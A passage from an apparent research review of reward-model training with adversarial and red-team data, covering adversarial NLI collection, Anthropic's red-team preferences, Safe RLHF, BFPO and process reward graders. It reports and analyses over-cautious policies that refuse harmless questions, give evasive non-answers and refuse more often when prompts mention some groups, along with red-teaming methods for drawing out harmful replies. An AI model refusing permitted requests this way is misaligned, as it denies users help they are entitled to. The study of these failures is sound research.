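All the new training data in the winning set came from attacks, so a high adversarial share does not always cause harm. A likely reason the result differs from Kaushik and colleagues' is that Wallace and colleagues' workers covered each passage more thoroughly. The BERT training sets contained about three questions per passage, so many ordinary questions remained unasked. Wallace and colleagues' workers had written about 220 sentences per passage after four rounds and 1,100 after 20. By then, accuracy had levelled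 off and more ordinary sentences added little.

Workers attacking an updated model had to keep finding something new. Their sentences were less alike than ordinary ones and contained more distinct word pairs (25,600 compared with 23,300, in samples of equal size). The label was also harder to predict from the sentence alone. A model without access to the passage was correct 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sentences.

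Workers who faced the fixed model could keep using the same tricks. Their success rate stayed roughly constant, while it fell for workers who faced the updated model. After 20 rounds, data from the fixed-model group still beat ordinary data, but by less than data from the updated-model group did. Ziegler's follow-up post described a similar problem in the injury project, where many contractors found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly. Ziegler and colleagues had updated the classifier only once during the tool-assisted round.

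Researchers wrote the test sentences to be challenging and varied, so the test is not a sample of ordinary inputs. Wallace and colleagues also reported accuracy on held-out sentences from the three groups combined, but two of those groups were writing attacks, so the combined accuracy could rise even if accuracy on easy sentences fell.

They did test the models on outside datasets, including one from MNLI, which had supplied some of the model's original training data. All the models, including the starting one, did about equally well. So twenty rounds of attacks neither clearly improved nor clearly worsened performance on inputs close to the original data, even though the later training used none of those data.

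Adversarial sentences cost about twice as much as ordinary ones. A developer with a small budget may therefore get more from ordinary data, which was also better in the early rounds.

### Small shares of hard examples

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, ran an experiment similar to Ziegler and colleagues'. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 natural language inference examples, then repeated the training with some examples swapped for harder ones from the same dataset. They replaced at most 500 examples per label, or 15% of the total across the three labels. As a control, they also swapped in randomly chosen examples.

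| New examples | Ordinary test | Easier outside datasets | Harder outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.6% | 79.2% | 59.5% |
| Those the model was least sure about | 92.8% | 80.3% | 61.1% |
| Those the model got wrong | 92.3% | 78.6% | 59.4% |

Choosing uncertain examples did at least as well as choosing randomly on all three measures. The differences were small, and the gain on the harder datasets became statistically significant only when Stacey and colleagues increased the number of training runs from five to 20. The result still agrees with Ziegler and colleagues' finding that replacing a modest share of ordinary data does little damage, and it comes from a much stronger model.

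Choosing examples that the model got wrong worked slightly worse than choosing examples at random. Many of the model's apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. When Stacey and colleagues checked 50 examples from each set, they disagreed with 54% of the labels on examples the model got wrong, 24% on uncertain examples and 4% on examples from the original data. A developer who collects a reward model's apparent failures could face the same problem. In Ziegler and colleagues' test data, two labellers disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones.

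Theory also suggests that a small share of hard examples is safer than a large one. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simplified classifier with m ordinary and n hard training examples. If the test data have the same proportions, adding hard examples raises overall accuracy as long as

n³ ≤ βm³

where β is a constant. Beyond that point, more hard examples lower it. If β were 1/8, for instance, the limit would be one hard example for every two ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary examples alone could start to fall sooner, because the overall figure includes the gains on hard ones.

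In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in six datasets into ten equal groups by how many language models had trouble with them. They trained seven models on one group at a time. Training on hard questions often improved accuracy on other hard questions without improving it on easy ones. On one reasoning dataset, it made a model worse at easy questions than it was before training. They did not train models on mixtures of easy and hard questions, so their results do not show how many easy questions would prevent the loss.

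*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that training a model only on the hard images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, raised its accuracy on ImageNet by 7.08%. Its accuracy fell by 14.07% on ImageNet-R, which shows similar objects in other visual styles. Training on images of medium difficulty also improved accuracy on ImageNet and avoided the loss on ImageNet-R, but the hard images would have looked like the better choice if the models had been tested only on ImageNet.

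Reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems has given conflicting results. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the hardest problems also solved easy ones and did best on a test with equal numbers of problems from five difficulty levels. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters did better when trained without the two hardest levels, even on test problems from the easier of those two levels. Training on a random subset of the same size gave worse results than training on the full dataset, so the improvement did not come from using less data. Problems far beyond a small model's ability may teach it little. The injury classifier was also small, with only 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues thought that many of its mistakes came from its limited ability to understand the stories.

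## Red-team judgements and the refusal of harmless questions

Chatbot developers find many edge cases by red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful replies from a model. Judgements of these conversations, called red-team data, help train the reward model. In the injury project, attacks made up about a ninth of the training data, and labellers answered the same question about attacks and ordinary stories. By contrast, red-team data can make up half of a chatbot's preference data, and raters often judge red-team conversations by a different standard from the one they apply to everyday requests.

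### Two datasets with different instructions

The best-known example is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), for which Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected two sets of preference pairs. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they picked one of two possible replies, and the conversation continued from there.

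For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any task that involved text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the red-team data, they tried to provoke harmful replies, such as advice on robbing a bank, and picked the more harmful one. In training, the less harmful reply counted as the better one.

The base dataset contains 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons, with about four comparisons per conversation. Later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-team ones, which reduced the red-team share from 49% to 27%.

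Asking workers to pick the more harmful of two replies made their attacks more productive. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, explain that showing two replies gave workers twice as many chances per turn to find a harmful one, and that continuing from the worse reply let them explore a weakness in depth. But continuing from the worse reply also made the conversations more harmful, so after the first turn the data contain few examples of a good reply to a hostile user. Bai and colleagues later advised other developers to have workers pick the better reply instead.

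Neither project defined harm, so workers used their own idea of it. In Ganguli and colleagues' project, about 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the data mostly reflect a small group's judgement.

The helpfulness conversations are a reasonable stand-in for ordinary inputs, but an imperfect one, because Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition and suspected that experienced workers drifted towards more esoteric topics.

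### Reward models trained on one kind of data

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 11 mixtures of the two datasets, from all helpfulness pairs to all red-team pairs in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 pairs, so each red-team pair replaced a helpfulness pair. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance on the other kind.

A reward model trained without ordinary pairs might be expected to guess on them, which would give an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy well below 50% means that the red-team pairs taught the model something that makes it usually prefer the worse of two ordinary replies. Missing ordinary data cannot explain this by itself, so the result is strong evidence that edge-case labels can distort the reward on ordinary inputs.

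However, the two groups of workers answered different questions. Covariate shift requires inputs and labels to stay related in the same way, and that condition fails here because a person could find one reply both more helpful and more harmful than another. The experiment shows that harmlessness labels on attacks predict helpfulness poorly, but it does not show that judgements of overall quality on the same attacks would also predict it poorly.

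Reward models trained on a mixture did well on both kinds of data, and larger models were less sensitive to the exact proportions. When the training data was all or nearly all of one kind, adding a small share of the other sharply improved the large models' accuracy. Further changes in the mix then made little difference.

Changing the weight on the red-team loss gave a similar pattern. When Bai and colleagues raised it from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness pairs fell by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion).

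Bai and colleagues suggest that a large reward model may first classify the conversation it is scoring and then apply the matching standard. Another of their experiments makes this plausible. They measured how far a prompt's internal representation in a language model lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts. In the best case, a random red-team prompt was farther away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, even though the method used no harmful examples. Adding ten harmful examples raised this to 94%. Larger models separated the two groups better, so they have more of the information needed to score each group differently.

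Mixing datasets does not always create a conflict. Large reward models trained on the helpfulness and red-team data plus summarisation comparisons were as accurate on each task as models trained on that task alone. Ganguli and colleagues also report that adding helpfulness data did not reduce a reward model's accuracy on harmlessness.

Calibration tests can detect changes in score gaps that don't show up in ranking accuracy. A reward model is well calibrated if raters prefer the higher-scoring reply as often as the score gap predicts. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning that raters agreed with their rankings more often than the score gaps predicted.

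In the one-slope example, conflicting edge pairs also shrank the gap on ordinary pairs long before they reversed it. But Bai and colleagues tested the mixed model on both kinds of data together and the helpfulness model on helpfulness data alone, so the mixed model's under-confidence could be limited to the red-team pairs.

The mixed reward models did not generally favour non-answers to ordinary questions. On a separate set of hand-written comparisons, the largest was right 86% of the time, and in each of its three most confident mistakes it wrongly preferred an answer to a non-answer. When a user asked how US presidential elections work, for example, it strongly preferred a polished explanation with wrong vote counts to a reply that admitted ignorance and suggested a Google search. Three examples cannot establish a rate, but they suggest that plentiful helpfulness data can keep a reward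 model from treating every refusal as good.

### How refusal becomes a shortcut

A small example shows how red-team data can teach a model to reward refusal regardless of the question. Suppose the reward model scores a refusal as *a*, plus *b* if the request is harmful, and scores an answer as 0. People want harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered, so let the true values be +2 for refusing a harmful request and −2 for refusing a harmless one. The correct weights are then *a* = −2 and *b* = 4.

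Red-team pairs contain only harmful requests, so they determine only that a + b = 2. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally until both equal 1. The reward model now gives the right score for refusing to help with a bank robbery, but it also gives a point for refusing to discuss yogurt. It predicts that people will prefer that refusal to an answer 73% of the time.

Ordinary pairs in which an answer is preferred to a refusal can fix this by setting a to −2. Pairs without a refusal don't help, because two informative replies to a question about yogurt provide no evidence about a.

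The fix also depends on whether the model can tell which requests are harmful. A model that cannot has only the first weight, so it must compromise between the two kinds of data, as in the one-slope example. A model that relies on a crude signal, such as the word "kill", may score refusals correctly on most questions but still reward refusals of safe questions that contain the word.

Refusals are less common in the red-team data than this account might suggest. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations with the preferred red-team replies and sorted them into three groups:

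| What the preferred reply did | Share |
|---|---|
| Refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
| Failed to answer, for example with nonsense, a repeated question or a statement that it did not understand | 44.5% |
| Gave a harmful reply that was less bad than the alternative | 43.7% |

Proper refusals therefore account for only about one in eight preferred replies. They could still be a strong cue, because the strength of the cue depends on how often a refusal is preferred to the reply it is paired with. Suppose refusals made up 12% of preferred replies and 2% of rejected ones, and no pair contained two refusals. The refusal would then be preferred in six out of seven pairs that contained one, and the Bradley–Terry model would give refusals an advantage of about 1.8 points. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled only the preferred replies, so the real rate is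 unknown.

The audit suggests a broader shortcut, in which the reward model learns to prefer any reply that doesn't engage with the request. More than half of the preferred replies in the sample didn't engage, and most of these were failures of a weak language model. A policy trained on such data might learn to say it doesn't understand a question it could easily answer.

Some of the red-team prompts were harmless. One worker asked whether time only flows forward, and another asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Workers still had to pick the more harmful reply, which could teach the reward model to penalise a normal answer to a normal question. Chehbouni and colleagues do not report how many of the prompts were harmless.

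### The yogurt question

The earlier example of a model refusing a question about the health benefits of yogurt comes from an experiment in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, published in October 2026. The paper introduces MAESTRO, a method for training one policy to follow different priorities. The user's prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and two reward models are weighted to match during training. Both are versions of the small language model GPT-2 large, each trained on one half of Anthropic's data.

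Policies refused harmless questions when the instruction put most of the weight on harmlessness. On the Anthropic data, policies that gave most weight to harmlessness got worse scores from the outside reward models on both harmlessness and helpfulness. The training and outside reward models scored the same text, so their disagreement is direct evidence about the reward. The problem affected every training method in the comparison.

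The two training rewards were also strongly opposed before any policy had learned to exploit them. On replies from a model trained for neither goal, they ranked only 26% of pairs in the same order, compared with about 50% expected for two unrelated scores. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that a reward model trained on one dataset does worse than chance on the other, although the rate of agreement between two reward models does not show which one people would agree with.

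According to the paper, the same problem did not appear in tests on BeaverTails because most questions in that dataset are harmful and refusal is the right response. In one of the paper's examples, though, the policy refused to say which animals one can hunt for fun when harmlessness had all the weight. With equal weights, it listed deer, turkey and other game and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. Hunting these animals is legal in many places, so the refusal arguably resembles the yogurt case.

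The yogurt example proves that the error exists, but the paper doesn't report how many harmless questions were refused, so we can't tell from it how common the error is. A developer would also rarely train a chatbot on a harmlessness reward alone.

### Over-cautious policies

Bai and colleagues saw similar behaviour in policies trained on a reward model that had learned from both datasets. Earlier in their project, many policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. For instance, the policies recommended therapy or other professional help when a user expressed even slight displeasure.

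To find out why, Bai and colleagues tracked the reward separately on red-team prompts and helpfulness prompts. The policy's scores on red-team prompts had reached the top of the range in the training data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were well within the normal range. They concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough.

A model can probably score very well on red-team prompts with replies such as "I can't answer that". To do this, it only has to recognise harmful requests, which is easier to learn than being helpful. More red-team data would not necessarily change this, because a refusal may already be the least harmful reply.

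Bai and colleagues would have preferred a model that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps tried to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". Their data contained few examples of such replies because workers had always continued the conversation from the worse reply.

As a partial remedy, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts when training the policy. This gave the policy more opportunities to earn reward by being helpful, and it became less evasive without any change to the reward model. Some evasiveness remained. When asked who the most beautiful person is, a later policy replied that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on such matters.

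Ganguli and colleagues had a language model write 16 replies, used the reward model to rank them, and showed workers the two least harmful. These systems were the hardest to attack at every model size, but they tended to be harmless by being evasive. The method involved no policy training, so the evasiveness came from the reward model's choices. The observation is informal, though, and it concerns attacks, where an evasive reply is often acceptable.

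Bai and colleagues trained their final policy on both helpfulness and red-team data, and the red-team data did not seem to make it worse at simple everyday requests. They hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant, on subjects such as correcting grammar or explaining fracking. Crowdworkers preferred the final policy's responses to the writers' 56% of the time, compared with 51% for a policy trained only for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues found these results somewhat inconsistent with their other rankings and thought the prompts were easy, so the five-point difference is weak evidence that the red-team data helped.

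### Refusal rates on safe questions

Chehbouni and colleagues measured refusals more systematically. They trained three language models on the helpfulness data alone, then repeated the training with the red-team data added. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model by making preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones.

They tested the policies on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts designed to expose exaggerated caution. Each policy answered every prompt 25 times.

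| Base model | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused, red-team data added | Unsafe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused, red-team data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

Red-team data made all three policies much more likely to refuse unsafe prompts, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. A loss of ordinary data cannot explain the increase in refusals of safe prompts, because the training data still contained every helpfulness pair. The increase occurred even though these pairs made up about 73% of the full dataset.

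These rates overstate the effect on ordinary inputs, because the safe prompts in XSTest touch on words and topics that trigger refusals, which most users' questions don't. The counting method may also inflate the rates. Chehbouni and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also catches replies that claim not to understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of replies from GPT-2 large after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness data alone.

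The models were small and old by 2024 standards. Chehbouni and colleagues chose them because they had not had extensive safety training, so any caution they learned would come from this dataset. The figures measure what the data can teach a small model, so they don't indicate how often 2026 chatbots refuse requests.

To see which words triggered refusals, Chehbouni and colleagues inserted 50 terms for groups of people into 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with "older" and 30% of those with "young". These differences broadly matched the training data, where words such as "old" and "young" were more common in helpfulness conversations, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in red-team ones.

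The policy had apparently learned to treat the mention of some groups as a sign of a harmful request. An average refusal rate would not show this, because the refusals of harmless questions mostly affect people who ask about those groups.

All these results concern policies. A DPO policy implies a reward for each reply, based on how much more likely training has made that reply, but Chehbouni and colleagues did not test how well this reward ranked pairs of replies. A refusal could also come from how the policy generalises.

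### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

One remedy is to score helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters to compare each pair of replies twice, once on each quality. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is rated more helpful than a refusal but less harmless. Raters also marked each reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

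The helpfulness labels train a reward model in the usual way, and the harmlessness labels train a second model that predicts cost. Its loss has an extra term for the safety marks. With s = +1 for a harmful reply, s = −1 for a safe one and C for the predicted cost, that term is

−log σ(s × C)

The cost model is trained to score harmful replies above zero and safe ones below it. Its scores can therefore show that a refusal and an answer are both safe enough, while comparisons alone can show only which is safer.

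The policy then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. In practice, training maximises reward − λ × cost, raising λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the policy meets the limit.

Suppose an answer about yogurt has a reward of 2 and a cost of −3, while a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −5. With λ = 0.2, the answer scores 2.6 and the refusal scores 0. With λ = 2, the answer scores 8 and the refusal scores 9. A separate cost model protects harmless questions from refusal only when λ is small. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a policy that still gives some harmful replies could partly offset them by refusing harmless questions.

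In the first of three rounds, the reward model ranked 78.1% of held-out pairs correctly for helpfulness, and the separate cost model ranked 74.5% correctly for harmlessness. Both learned from the same questions and replies, many of which concerned safety. Training on edge-case prompts therefore does not have to make a reward model score refusals highly. If raters judge the replies to those prompts for helpfulness, the model can learn to predict helpfulness from them. But Dai and colleagues did not report accuracy on everyday questions alone.

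Raters also agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they had to give one overall preference (61.7%).

After three rounds, the policy's share of harmful replies to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Its helpfulness, as rated by humans, rose by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to beating the starting model in about 89% of comparisons.

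Dai and colleagues also trained policies with fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. Very high or low values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even moderate values of 1 and 2 gave worse results than adjusting λ during training. A policy trained on the single overall preference became more helpful but improved much less on harmlessness. Having raters weigh both considerations in one label can therefore make a policy too permissive rather than too quick to refuse.

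Two of the three sources of evaluation prompts were the 14 harm categories and red-teaming, so the gain in helpfulness is partly on sensitive questions. The gain is only indirect evidence about requests like the one about yogurt.

### Harmless questions that look harmful

Another remedy is to add preference pairs in which the question resembles a harmful one but an answer is better than a refusal. In the example with weights a and b, ordinary questions correct the general bias toward refusals. They do less to correct a model that treats a harmless word or topic as a sign of harm, because few of them contain that word or topic. Safe questions about killing a computer process or about a religious minority would provide examples in which the word or topic doesn't indicate harm.

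Chehbouni and colleagues tested the opposite approach, removing the cue. They deleted every conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms for groups of people and retrained the policies. The refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2% for GPT-2 large and from 26.0% to 21.4% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia, from 16.0% to 17.2%. All three policies also refused fewer unsafe prompts, with the rate for GPT-2 large falling from 61.2% to 49.2%.

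Deleting the conversations therefore reduced some false alarms but also removed useful data. Adding safe look-alikes would keep the red-team data and might avoid this loss. It should also help large models more, because they are better at telling a harmful request from a harmless one that uses the same words. The deletion experiment supports the idea that misleading cues cause some of the refusals, but it did not test adding look-alikes.

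### Combining helpfulness and safety data

Separate reward and cost models take a lot of labelling and computing, so some researchers have looked for ways to train a policy directly on both kinds of data. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, proposed a method called BFPO, which takes into account both which reply is more helpful and whether each reply is safe. It sets a target for how strongly the policy should favour the more helpful reply:

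target = 1.5 × S1 − 0.5 × S2 − 0.5

S1 is 1 if the more helpful reply is safe and 0 if not, and S2 is the same for the less helpful reply.

| More helpful reply | Less helpful reply | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.0 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 |

The second row matters most for harmless questions. If both an answer and a refusal are safe, training favours the answer because it is more helpful. The same pair might teach the policy to refuse if it appeared in red-team data labelled only for harm.

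Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 30,000 pairs labelled for helpfulness and 30,000 from a safety dataset. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, and safety by the share of replies that were harmless when prompts invited harmful ones.

| Training data | Method | Helpfulness score | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
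| Helpfulness only | DPO | 10.99 | 62.9% |
| Safety only | DPO | 4.34 | 96.9% |
| Both | DPO | 14.71 | 39.7% |
| Both | IPO | 13.15 | 89.8% |
| Both | BFPO | 13.33 | 95.2% |

The policy trained only on safety data scored less than half as high on helpfulness as the one trained only on helpfulness data. Not all of its failures were refusals. When asked for a code snippet for a Python loop, it replied that Python has loops and explained what they are for, but gave no code.

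Simply mixing the data had the opposite effect from the one Bai and colleagues struggled with. The DPO policy trained on both datasets had the highest helpfulness score in the table, but it gave fewer harmless replies than the policy trained without safety data. The datasets and the training method, as well as the proportions of the mixture, evidently affect whether helpfulness or harmlessness suffers.

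BFPO did well on both measures, but most of its advantage over DPO may come from aiming for a fixed gap between two replies, instead of widening it without limit, and not from its safety targets. IPO, an existing method, also aims for a fixed gap, and it got nearly the same helpfulness score as BFPO on a plain mixture. BFPO gave about five percentage points more harmless replies than IPO.

Zhang and colleagues also compared BFPO with Beaver, the policy that Dai and colleagues trained with separate reward and cost models. Beaver scored only 1.00 on AlpacaEval. This score is weak evidence about whether separate models are a remedy, because Beaver started from an older and weaker language model than Mistral.

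In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues took Zephyr, a chatbot based on Mistral and trained only for helpfulness, and collected just 1,500 prompts to which it had given harmful replies. Software supplied the safety and helpfulness labels. After Zephyr was trained on these prompts with BFPO, the share of its replies that were harmless rose from 62.9% to 88.8%, and its helpfulness score rose from 10.99 to 14.41. Training with DPO on the same prompts raised them to 74.4% and 13.07.

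A modest set of red-team prompts improved safety without making the policy worse at general instructions, even though the new data contained no ordinary requests. But Zhang and colleagues tested only the policies, and AlpacaEval was not designed to detect unnecessary refusals. A policy could score higher on general instructions even if it began to refuse more harmless questions about drugs, weapons or religion.

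## Convincing wrong solutions in the training of mathematics graders

Red-team workers and helpfulness workers judged replies by different standards, so it is hard to tell how much of the conflict came from the choice of examples. Mathematics largely avoids this problem, because an algebra mistake is a mistake in both a typical solution and an unusual one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models trained on deliberately chosen solutions with those trained on random ones, and tested both on ordinary solutions.

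### Scoring each step

Their graders are process reward models, which score every step of a solution. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether the final answer is right, so it may reward a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. To train a process reward model, people read a solution line by line and mark each step as good, bad or neutral. Training uses these labels only up to the first mistake. Like the injury labels, they are judgements of single items, not preference pairs.

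The grader scores a whole solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step is correct. A ten-step solution with an estimate of 0.98 for every step scores 0.82. If the estimate for one step falls to 0.30, the score drops to 0.25.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions written by a language model. They mostly showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which the best grader at the time scored highly even though their final answers didn't match the known ones. The grader must have missed at least one mistake in each of these solutions, so the labels are likely to be useful for training it.

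This made the data very unlike the language model's normal output. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions were correct, although 73.1% of the steps were. The resulting grader still did well on ordinary samples. When it chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of test problems, compared with 69.6% for taking the most common answer. But Lightman and colleagues could not afford human labels for a second, random dataset of the same size, so they tested the effect of selection on smaller models.

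### Selected against random solutions

In their smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues used the large grader in place of human labellers. It marked a step as wrong if it assigned more than a 20% chance of a mistake. They chose this strict cut-off because the large grader rated steps slightly too highly.

The selection worked as follows:

1. They trained a small grader, the selector, on one solution to each problem.
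2. The selector scored 1,000 solutions to each problem.
3. They filled 80% of the labelling budget with the wrong-answer solutions that the selector scored highest.
4. They filled the other 20% with the highest-scoring solutions that remained, whether right or wrong.
5. The large grader labelled the chosen solutions, and a new grader trained on those labels.

If a grader trained on ten solutions per problem, for example, eight would be convincing solutions with wrong answers. The comparison graders trained on the same number of solutions drawn at random, so the experiment tests the effect of replacing ordinary data rather than adding to it.

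Each finished grader then chose the best of 500 new samples for each test problem, and Lightman and colleagues checked the chosen sample's final answer against the known answer. The test therefore does not depend on the large grader's labels. The samples were unfiltered, so they are ordinary inputs in their normal proportions.

Lightman and colleagues estimated that selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random labelling, so 38 selected solutions per problem would be worth about 100 random ones. This figure is better read as a rough summary than as a constant, because they got it by comparing the slopes of lines fitted to each method's results. The number of solutions per problem was on a logarithmic scale, where different slopes imply that the advantage of selection varies with that number. For example, if the two lines start together at one solution per problem and the line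 for selection is 20% steeper, 10 selected solutions match 16 random ones, while 100 match about 250.

The grader trained on selected data fell slightly below its trend line only at the largest budget, 200 solutions per problem. Lightman and colleagues' best explanation was a lack of variety, since 200 is a large share of a pool of 1,000. The arithmetic supports this explanation. The budget calls for 160 convincing wrong solutions, but if the language model solves a problem 90% of the time, the pool contains only about 100 wrong solutions of any kind. For harder problems, filling the budget means including less convincing wrong solutions, so the selected set becomes less distinctive.

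They also tried retraining the selector on all the labels collected so far, which should have kept it focused on mistakes that the grader still missed. The process was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the final graders were no better than those from a fixed selector. The gain of 2.6 therefore comes from a single round of selection by a weak model. By contrast, Wallace and colleagues' crowdworkers produced better training data when they faced a model that the researchers kept updating.

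### What choosing the best of 500 measures

When a grader chooses the best of 500 solutions, some of its errors matter much more than others. As in the earlier best-of-16 example, a rare flaw can decide the result if the grader overrates solutions that have it. Confusing two obviously bad solutions has no effect, because neither would have been chosen. A grader could also score every solution to a problem too low without changing the result, as long as their order stayed the same.

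Convincing wrong solutions decide the outcome of this test because they are rare among all samples but common among the top candidates, from which the grader chooses. If the labels cover the eight most convincing wrong solutions in a pool of 1,000, about four equally convincing ones should appear in 500 new samples. The result is good evidence that selecting such solutions for labeling improves the grader's choice among ordinary samples, but weaker evidence about its accuracy on a typical sample.

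### Selection by uncertainty

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on individual solutions. Its method, ActPRM, selects solutions that the grader is unsure about, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. A later section covers the same kind of selection for general preferences.

ActPRM's grader is a language model with many small output layers, or heads, that each estimate the probability that a step is correct. This ensemble takes little compute because the heads share the rest of the network. ActPRM sends a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted mistake, the heads' average estimate is between 5% and 95% or they disagree by more than a small threshold. Using both tests worked better than using either alone, and the benefit of extra heads levelled off at about 32. The labels came from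 QwQ-32B, a language model that reasons at length before it answers.

The main measure was ProcessBench, in which a grader must find the first mistake in a solution written by a language model, or report that there is none. Its F1 score is high only if the grader does well on both flawed and correct solutions, so a grader that rejected every solution would score badly.

With labels for half of a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached an F1 score of 67.3%, matching a grader trained on labels for the whole pool. Random selection with the same number of labels scored 3.3 percentage points lower. ActPRM reached 68.0% with 62.5% of the labels. These figures come from the best of 12 combinations of thresholds, though most of the others also beat random selection.

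Duan and colleagues then applied the method to about 1.06 million new solutions and kept 563,030 for labelling, 47% fewer. The final grader scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, compared with 74.3% for the best earlier grader of its size. On PRMBench, where the mistakes come from altering correct steps, it scored 65.5%, the same as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The developers of that grader had labelled 860,000 solutions by two methods and discarded the 40% on which the labels disagreed.

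Duan and colleagues estimate that ActPRM needed 20% of the labelling compute of Universal-PRM, the previous leader on ProcessBench. Most of this saving came from asking the labelling model about each solution once, instead of four times as Universal-PRM did, rather than from selecting which solutions to label. ActPRM still used 624,000 labelled solutions, compared with 690,000 for Universal-PRM.

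The fairest comparison used 256,000 solutions chosen by ActPRM and 256,000 drawn at random from the whole pool, all labelled by the same model. Training on the chosen solutions gave consistently better ProcessBench scores. However, both runs started from a grader already trained on uncertain cases, which probably favoured the chosen solutions. Such a grader already scores many of the solutions in a random sample correctly, so it learns little from them.

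Another result shows more directly how performance on easy inputs changed. Duan and colleagues continued training Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on the solutions that ActPRM had chosen. The table gives the model's F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench, which range from school word problems to olympiad mathematics.

| Source of problems | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 82.4% | 82.7% | +0.3 |
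| MATH (competition problems) | 77.6% | 82.0% | +4.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 67.5% | 72.0% | +4.5 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 66.3% | 67.3% | +1.0 |

Training on the uncertain cases improved the grader on harder problems, while its performance on the easiest ones stayed about the same. This is the hoped-for pattern from targeted feedback, but there was no matching run with random data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from extra training alone.

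The variety of problems may matter as much as difficulty. Duan and colleagues report that a grader trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, which cover at most 12,000 problems, scored 57.5% on ProcessBench. A grader trained on one solution to each of 100,000 randomly chosen problems scored 67.3%. The datasets also differ in who labelled them and which model wrote the solutions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of variety. It is, however, consistent with the explanation for the shortfall at 200 solutions per problem.

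### Mixed solutions and noisy labels

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more recent comparison with random selection, using problems that combine text and images. Software had already labelled the steps in the dataset's 565,096 solutions. For each step, a language model continued the solution from there 16 times, and the step counted as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer.

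This rule can label mistaken steps "correct". If one in 20 continuations from a mistaken step recovers by luck, the step has a 56% chance of getting that label. Labels therefore tend to be least reliable on the hardest-looking solutions, where few continuations succeed.

Li and colleagues trained graders on different quarters of the dataset and tested them on steps that people had labelled.

| Training solutions | Score (F1) |
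|---|---|
| All of them | 65.1% |
| Random quarter | 63.4% |
| Quarter with the fewest successful continuations | 64.2% |
| Quarter favouring a mix of right and wrong steps | 64.7% |
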